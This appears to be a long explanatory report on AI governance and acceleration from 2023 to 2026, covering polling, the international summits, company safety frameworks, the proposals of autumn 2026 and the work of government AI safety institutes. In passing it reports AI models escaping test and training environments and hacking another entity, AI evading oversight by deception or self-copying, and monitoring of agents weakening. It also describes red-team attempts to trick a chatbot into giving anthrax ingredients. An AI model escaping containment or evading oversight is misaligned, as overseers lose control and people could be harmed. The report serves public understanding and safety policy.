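# Governance gains and acceleration during the surge of attention to AI, 2023–2026

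## The surge of attention and how to count its effects

Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) went from a specialist subject to one that legislatures, investors and voters argue about. Governments founded institutes to test advanced AI models and passed the first laws written for them. Meanwhile, companies spent record sums on data centres and chips, and beating China to powerful AI became a stated aim of US policy. Many of the people who had wanted the world to notice advanced AI did so because they thought it was dangerous. They now disagree about whether the attention has restrained AI or sped it up.

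Most of that argument is about eight developments. Five are attempts at governance: the international AI summits and the promises companies made around them, the government AI safety institutes, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, California's SB 53 and the contest over state laws, and the American executive orders on AI. The other three concern acceleration, which means AI development that goes faster than it otherwise would, or the investment and policy that speed it up. They are the spending on giant data centres, the US export controls on AI chips, and the argument in Washington that AI is a race. In this debate, attention means how prominent AI and its long-run stakes are among the public, the press, investors and officials.

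### Chronology

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, gathered signatures from leading researchers and company heads for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov (2023), which had tracked British views of threats to human survival for six years, recorded a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who counted AI among the top threats.

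The peaks of 2025 had more to do with rivalry between states. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia lost about a sixth of their value in a day. At a June hearing of a House committee on competition with China, members talked openly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and about losing control of it. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many colleagues.

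Another peak, probably the largest, came in September 2026 after a run of public warnings from people in the industry. The polls are evidence of this peak, since news organisations tend to pay for polls on what their audiences are already discussing. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an agency report carried by The Express Tribune on 16 September, found that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its British survey to a series of warnings that same week. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though respondents worried much more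 about people using AI to harm others.

### Measures of attention

The difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and a lower figure from an earlier poll doesn't establish a trend, because the questions differ. Comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare, as Our World in Data points out, and most surveys cover a single point in time. Some pollsters ask about AI as a product, including chatbots, deepfakes and workplace tools, while others ask what AGI might eventually do to humanity. These are separate concerns, since a person can worry a great deal about deepfakes without ever thinking about extinction.

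A few series repeat the same question or count. Pew Research Center, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), reports yearly answers to a question about the increased use of AI in daily life, which concerns products. On the stakes of AI, YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, MarketingProfs reported YouGov's result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more results. For legislatures, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counts the witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress. The previous edition counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries.

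| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| US adults very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov; late 2024 from MarketingProfs) | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (Nov–Dec) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress (Stanford HAI) | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
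| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 75 countries (Stanford HAI) | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | – |

Concern about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and had barely changed by December 2022. It jumped 14 points by the following summer and has stayed within two points of that level since. Views have changed more within some groups, mainly adults under 30, whose concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. In the other opinion series, the share of adults who expect AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next twenty years has risen from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

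Concern about extinction, by contrast, was highest in April 2023, fell ten points by the end of 2024, and had recovered most of the loss by June 2025. The late-2024 and June 2025 surveys each had about 1,100 respondents and so a margin of error of roughly four points. The margin of error on the difference between them is therefore about 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, only slightly less than the seven-point recovery. The wording adds noise too, because respondents can take "how concerned are you" to mean how likely they think extinction is or how terrible it would be.

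By September 2026, concern about AI had risen more among liberals than among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures at 61% and 44%. In a separate survey that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This partisan divide among voters could make it harder to pass AI laws that need votes from both parties.

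Officials' attention rose faster than the public's. The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose sevenfold in one year, a timing that Stanford HAI notes fits the arrival of generative AI tools in late 2022. Industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while academia's fell to 15%. Outside the United States, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) had listed some parliamentary action on AI in 67 countries by April 2026.

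Much of this official attention goes to AI products. At a House roundtable, according to an article republished by Rep. Min's office, members worried about civil servants pasting sensitive data into chatbots, AI pornography using a real person's likeness, military systems that might refuse lethal orders, and energy use. *What Washington Says About AGI* gives a rough count of how many members of Congress pay attention to AGI, using one AI model to research every member's public statements and another to score them. The models found nothing substantial on AI from 151 members, and only about 20 seemed to take AGI seriously.

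AI did not become a voting priority either. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two top issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 1% or fewer named technology in each month from March to September 2026, though Gallup has no separate category for AI. Around the midterm elections that November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Local effects may matter more to voters. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

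### Disagreement about the direction of the effect

The hopeful view is that attention gives officials a reason to act. Ministers and legislators have limited time and spend none of it on subjects nobody asks about. Rules become easier to defend once voters worry. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

Attention can also narrow what officials can do. When few people follow a subject, a ministry may get an ambitious measure through without much resistance. When many people are watching, the safe course is the smallest measure that satisfies both voters and the main companies. On this view, a surge produces a lot of policy, but most of it is weak.

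A more serious worry is that people will draw the wrong lesson. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this worry in early 2023 in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on the blog Cold Takes. Suppose someone wants a friend to care about the risks of AI. A warning about haste won't make sense until the friend accepts that AI could be enormously powerful, so the conversation starts there. But the power is easier to grasp than the danger, so the friend might miss the warning and go help the right people build AI first.

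Karnofsky called the friend's view the competition frame, in which what matters is who builds powerful AI. In the contrasting caution frame, a race could leave everyone worse off, whoever wins it. People in the caution frame want more trust between the great powers, less investment in AI research, and common standards with monitoring. People in the competition frame want more investment at home, faster work at favoured laboratories and a harder line abroad. Karnofsky sympathised with both but expected the competition frame to win by default, especially in national security circles, where people are already used to trying to stay ahead of other countries. Even warning that AI is dangerous can backfire, because it implies that AI is powerful. Karnofsky proposed explaining how an AI system could harm the people who build it, since that gives nobody a reason to hurry.

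At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi made a leap much like the friend's. He played a clip from *The Matrix*, described its rogue machine army as a form of AGI, and went straight on to China's "all-out push to dominate AGI", which he said America could not allow (U.S. Congress, 2025). But at the same hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any state, including the United States, might lose control of such a system, which is the caution frame almost word for word.

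*What Washington Says About AGI* allows a rough count. It names 21 members who take AGI seriously. By its descriptions, seven care only or mainly about losing a race to China, and most of the rest show at least some concern for safety. So the friend's mistake was common, but not the usual result, among members who had thought about AGI. The race is a more prominent concern across Congress as a whole, since most members who speak about AI bring up China. The author admits that the scores are noisy, and public statements are a poor guide to votes. The count also can't show where the racing view came from. Some of these members may have got it from warnings about AI, but they could as easily have got it from older worries about China or from companies that used the race argument in their lobbying.

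Karnofsky rejected the argument that warnings about AI did net harm by drawing in money. Others have reasoned that anyone able to build AGI was already trying, so publicity could change little. One reply is that governments were hardly trying before ChatGPT, and even a middle-sized state could add tens of billions of dollars if it came to believe in the technology. The disagreement depends on whether the warnings or ChatGPT persuaded the newcomers.

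Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, raised a different objection in mid-2023, just after the extinction statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years off, so the outreach might have succeeded too soon. In that case the public would hear urgent warnings, see useful products and some ordinary harms, and conclude by about 2028 that the experts had raised a false alarm. Leaders who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be embarrassed, and they would be hardest to persuade again just when the real danger arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not call the outreach wrong, and allowed that it might prove necessary, but advised being open about the uncertainty over dates, expecting pushback from the many AI researchers who were unconvinced, and staying on good terms with people working on AI's present harms, who might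 look as if they had been right.

Critics answered that AI would keep impressing people, so few would feel deceived. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that this was at least plausible. Others were less sure, since a technology that keeps impressing people while seeming harmless may make the warnings look even sillier. So far, events have favored the critics. Concern about extinction fell in 2024 but then rose again, and the technology advanced much faster than the cry-wolf scenario assumed.

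### Counting effects

All these arguments compare what happened with what would have happened without the surge of attention. For any outcome, such as a law or a year's investment, the effect of attention is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the actual outcome and Y₀ is the counterfactual, the outcome in the same years without the surge. Because only Y₁ can be observed, any estimate of Y₀ needs an argument, and anyone who argues carelessly will attribute everything that happened after 2022 to attention.

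The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the United States imposed its main export controls on AI chips in October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT was released. The surge of attention therefore cannot have prompted either measure, though it may have influenced how they later developed.

A harder problem is that attention and investment share a cause. ChatGPT showed both the public and investors what AI could do, so attention and investment would have risen together after November 2022 even if neither had influenced the other. Pew's 14-point jump is similarly hard to attribute, because the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the two surveys, and no poll can separate their effects. Influence also runs from investment to attention, since investment pays for better products, which draw more attention.

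To judge the people who raised the alarm, the relevant comparison is with a world in which ChatGPT came out but nobody organised the letter or the statement. That world differs from the real one much less than a world without ChatGPT, where almost everything that matters here would be different. Evidence that ChatGPT set off an investment boom therefore does very little to show whether the people who raised the alarm did.

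To count the effects accurately, we ask three questions about each of the eight developments. The first is what it delivered. A law in force, a completed test of a model or money spent counts for more than an announcement, and we count a promise as delivered only once someone has kept it.

Another kind of evidence is the reason given for an action at the time. Speeches, legal preambles, company filings and letters often include one, and it may be something other than public concern. For example, the Office of Rep. Casar published a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings on AI, citing incidents at AI companies, including three in which Anthropic's models left their testing environment to hack another entity. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because politicians like to cite whatever is popular. They are still better evidence than a coincidence of dates, and stronger tests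 of causation require comparing all eight cases.

The last question is what remains in December 2026. Some measures adopted in 2023 have since lost their legal force, funding or name, while a data centre built that year is still running. But a repealed order can leave behind trained staff or companies that keep testing voluntarily, so the answer has to cover more than the text of the rules.

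## The international AI summits and the companies' promises

Of the eight developments, the AI summits have the clearest link to the warnings of spring 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the extinction statement within days and in early June announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in a speech shortly before the summit opened.

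Three more summits followed. Their declarations are not binding, but the meetings also produced a scientific report on the risks of AI and a set of safety promises by companies, both of which had more substance.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that governments needed to work together on the problem.

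On the more selective second day, ten countries and the EU met the main Western developers to discuss testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, Britain had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.

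South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, largely by video. The agenda already included innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The ministers' statement still included specific dangers. In it, countries recognised that severe risks could come from AI able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself (UK government, 2024). The United States signed, along with 26 other countries and the EU. China joined the discussions but did not sign.

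By the Paris summit of February 2025, the focus had shifted away from safety. France called it the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the UK refused. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

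India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 went further in the same direction. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a shift in attention from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, including skills, access to AI, energy efficiency and economic growth. Fortune (2026) judged the week strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. Companies jointly promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but neither promise concerned catastrophic risk.

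The United States and the rest of the G7 endorsed the declaration, as did China. Counts of the signatories differ. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two international organisations, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports 89 countries and the EU, and the Indian information portal Vikaspedia reports 91 countries and organisations. Late signatures probably explain most of the difference.

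| Summit | Countries behind the main statement | United States | China | Joint promises by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Signed | Signed | Work with governments on testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Publish and follow safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed | No new promise on severe risks |
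| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 to 89 | Signed | Signed | Share usage data, test in more languages |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations lost most of their content on catastrophic risk. The United States signed in New Delhi a day after Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, which shows how little the declaration required. Some of the change in focus is to be expected, because a summit attended by many poorer countries will naturally spend more time on who gets access to AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

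### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments commissioned a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI. It was to pull together the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, without recommending policies. The obvious model is the UN's climate panel, but governments approve that panel's summaries line by line. For the AI report, they nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, and Bengio and the writers decide what goes in.

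An interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, by 75 experts, came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with 96 experts and a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. Because AI was moving too fast for a yearly report, the team added two shorter updates in autumn 2025. The second full edition, by more than 100 experts, appeared in February 2026. *Time* magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one.

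It is much harder to find a government decision that the report changed. The best evidence comes from California, where a group of experts appointed by the governor adopted the report's three categories of risk in its own report of June 2025. Legislators then drew on the group's work for SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. This influence was indirect and limited to a state government, and the legislators might well have written much the same bill without the international report. A common reference work can also help in ways that go unrecorded, for example by sparing a small ministry from deciding which experts to believe. But the report's defenders can't point to anything like a treaty or a national law that rests on it. The report also depends heavily on Britain, whose AI institute provides the secretariat.

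### The Seoul commitments

The companies' promises at Seoul are easier to check. The UK government announced that 16 companies, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 signatories by February 2025.

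AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, groups the commitments under three outcomes. Companies would manage the risks of their models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. It also promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it would keep risks below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

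The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains how such a framework is meant to work. The developer first names a dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and then tests the model for it. In one design, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the difference in success rates measures how much the model adds. If the result crosses the developer's threshold, the developer has to apply the safeguards it specified in advance. The weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds and mostly judges its own test results.

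METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. They made up 60% of the signatories and included none of the three Chinese ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit began. Several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the days around the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. xAI released only a draft by the deadline and took six months to publish the final version, which it had promised within three.

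Reviewers have rated these frameworks poorly. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said at what point they would pause development. A low score isn't a breach of the Seoul commitments, which were much looser than these criteria, but vague thresholds make it nearly impossible to tell whether a company has broken its commitments.

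The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* from the same month graded eight companies on a wider range of safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five were in the D range.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in August 2025 of breaking the Seoul commitments, because it had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March but published a detailed safety document only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no body existed to settle the dispute.

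OpenAI and Anthropic have also weakened their promises to stop. Each had written its own rules and could change them when they became burdensome. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a firm commitment to pause with a much more conditional one, arguing that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers.

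### Words or norms

There has been reason to doubt the companies' promises from the start. At Bletchley, companies agreed to give the British institute access for testing, but six months later three of four major developers had still not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government answered that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

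Supporters of the summits never expected the promises to be enough. Bengio, quoted by Tech Monitor, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an important step but thought regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Something like this happened in 2025, when the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both made a written safety framework part of the rules for the largest developers. Some of the twelve companies that had adopted such frameworks voluntarily were now legally required to have one.

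Legislators could have taken the idea of safety frameworks directly from the companies rather than from the summits. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and a California bill introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, would have required developers to write safety protocols. The EU had also settled the main duties in its AI Act by then. The summits seem to have had the more modest effect of spreading the practice from three companies to about a dozen and giving it a common form. That probably made the later laws easier to pass, since a company can hardly call a duty unworkable when it has promised to do the same thing voluntarily.

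On this evidence, the description "only words" fits the declarations but not the Seoul commitments. But lawmakers mostly adopted the easier half of those commitments, the duty to write and publish a framework. Companies still largely decide for themselves which risks would make them stop.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

After a run of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments, governments and companies returned to the question of how to control AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super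 Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord's outside auditor improves on Seoul, where companies promised less about independent checks. But the accord creates no legal duties; Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

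In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because caution puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone. The company had paused training of its most capable models in September after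 an AI agent escaped its training environment.

To agree on a limit to capability, developers need a common way to measure it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i of a test text with N tokens, its loss is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they can monitor their models well enough.

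Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. But it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same in OpenAI's own figures, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Scores also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and on the test text it uses, which makes different companies' scores hard to compare. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity worth tracking, and the large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 suggests that it may matter more now than it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

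Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The two companies now agree on the aim but not on how to measure capability. Altman and Brockman have not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Much the same gaps weakened the Seoul commitments.

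The British proposal has a better chance of involving China. On the same day as OpenAI's essay, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public good. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

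Burnham's reason is close to the one Sunak gave in 2023, but he fears a more specific event, AI that improves itself without human direction. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes the familiar obstacles of American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text or strip it of substance. Britain is also putting off a law of its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

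## What government AI safety institutes delivered

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments mostly judge their own test results. Government AI safety institutes exist partly to give a second opinion. They test the most capable models, study the risks and advise officials, but most have no power to regulate. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, traces them to April 2023, when Britain set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind most AI products. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute.

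The UK taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute was announced after ChatGPT and the pause letter but before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have prompted it. Ministers said they did not know enough about AI. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, governments could make effective policy only if they understood the technology better, and the institute would help keep the country from being caught off guard. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, the same month as the Bletchley summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and standards.

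### How an institute tests a model

To test a model, an institute first needs access to it. Anyone can download a model if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that training produces. The leading American models are closed, so an institute needs the developer's consent to test them. In 2023, Rishi Sunak got promises of early access from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The British institute, AISI, said in 2024 that it concentrated on testing models likely to match or beat the best existing ones.

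The amount of access a developer gives testers matters, as well as the timing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the British testers received for their work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5: prototypes of the safeguards, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and versions of the models with some of the refusals removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse, and OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so the testers can find flaws that an outsider would struggle to find.

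The tests check whether a model can do something dangerous at all, and whether the safeguards on the finished product would stop a determined user. For the first question, testers prefer a version without refusals, since a refusal would hide the ability. AISI built its first test suites around cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, AI agents that act on their own, safeguards and effects on society. The simplest tests consist of hundreds of automatically marked questions. In harder ones, the model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated computer network.

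*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, describes a test of safeguards in London in May 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to try to trick it into answering.

When testers find a flaw, they report it to the developer, who may fix it and ask them to test again. The institute also briefs its own government and sometimes allied ones, and publishes some of its findings. The British institute keeps some of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests. It does not certify any model as safe. If a developer ignores a finding and releases the model anyway, neither the British nor the American institute can do anything about it.

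Good test results are also hard to interpret. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because someone with better tools or more patience might get it to succeed. AISI has found that letting an AI agent use more computing power during a test changes its measured ability and even how fast frontier AI appears to improve.

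### Money, staff and powers

The British institute, AISI, is the largest for which official figures are available. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did most of its work as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

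| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 |
| Present name | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
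| Head | Interim director | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Power to demand access or block a release | None | None |

Press accounts differ on the ratio between the two budgets. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at slightly more than a sixth. The AP story counts only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer adds $5 million, one year's share of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. By either estimate, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

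Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). IFP, a think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the jobs the Trump administration's own AI plan gives the centre, which include testing models, writing standards and watching developments abroad.

Japan founded its institute in early 2024. Kore and Dhawan count India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel in a second wave, and Singapore gave similar work to an existing research centre. Australia has since joined them. These bodies differ a lot, and countries use the term "institute" very loosely. By 2025, several countries had announced an institute but not yet given it the staff to test a frontier model.

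### What the institutes published

The British institute began testing models before release around the start of 2024. By October 2026 it had published nearly a hundred posts, though only about ten report tests of named models. Many of the others describe methods or tools. The best known tool is Inspect, free software for testing language models, which the institute released in spring 2024. Its American counterpart has also used it. Later releases include a software library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI and a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, that tests whether an AI agent can break out of the closed environment it runs in.

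Britain has also paid for research elsewhere. In April 2025 it gave grants to 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI. In February 2026 a larger programme funded 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. By then, partners had brought that programme's total to £27 million, more than twice the annual budget of the American centre.

The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of its own tests. Others would find it hard to build up such a series of tests, because a company sees mainly its own models and outside researchers usually see a model only after release. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. A December update, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*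 (2026), uses pre-release tests and finds that several properties that let people supervise AI agents are weakening.

The American centre's best-known public work concerns Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The centre chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It then ran the model itself and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check its set-up.

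The centre combined the results using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). The centre chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. On its published scale, 200 extra points of ability triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

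A score of 800 put DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag had appeared to be only two months. Most of the difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 came from three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hacking challenges, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32%. GPT-5.5 also led in rewriting software in another programming language (78% to 44%) and in abstract puzzles (79% to 46%). The two models were almost level in mathematics. The software and puzzle tasks are not public, so neither company is likely to have trained on them.

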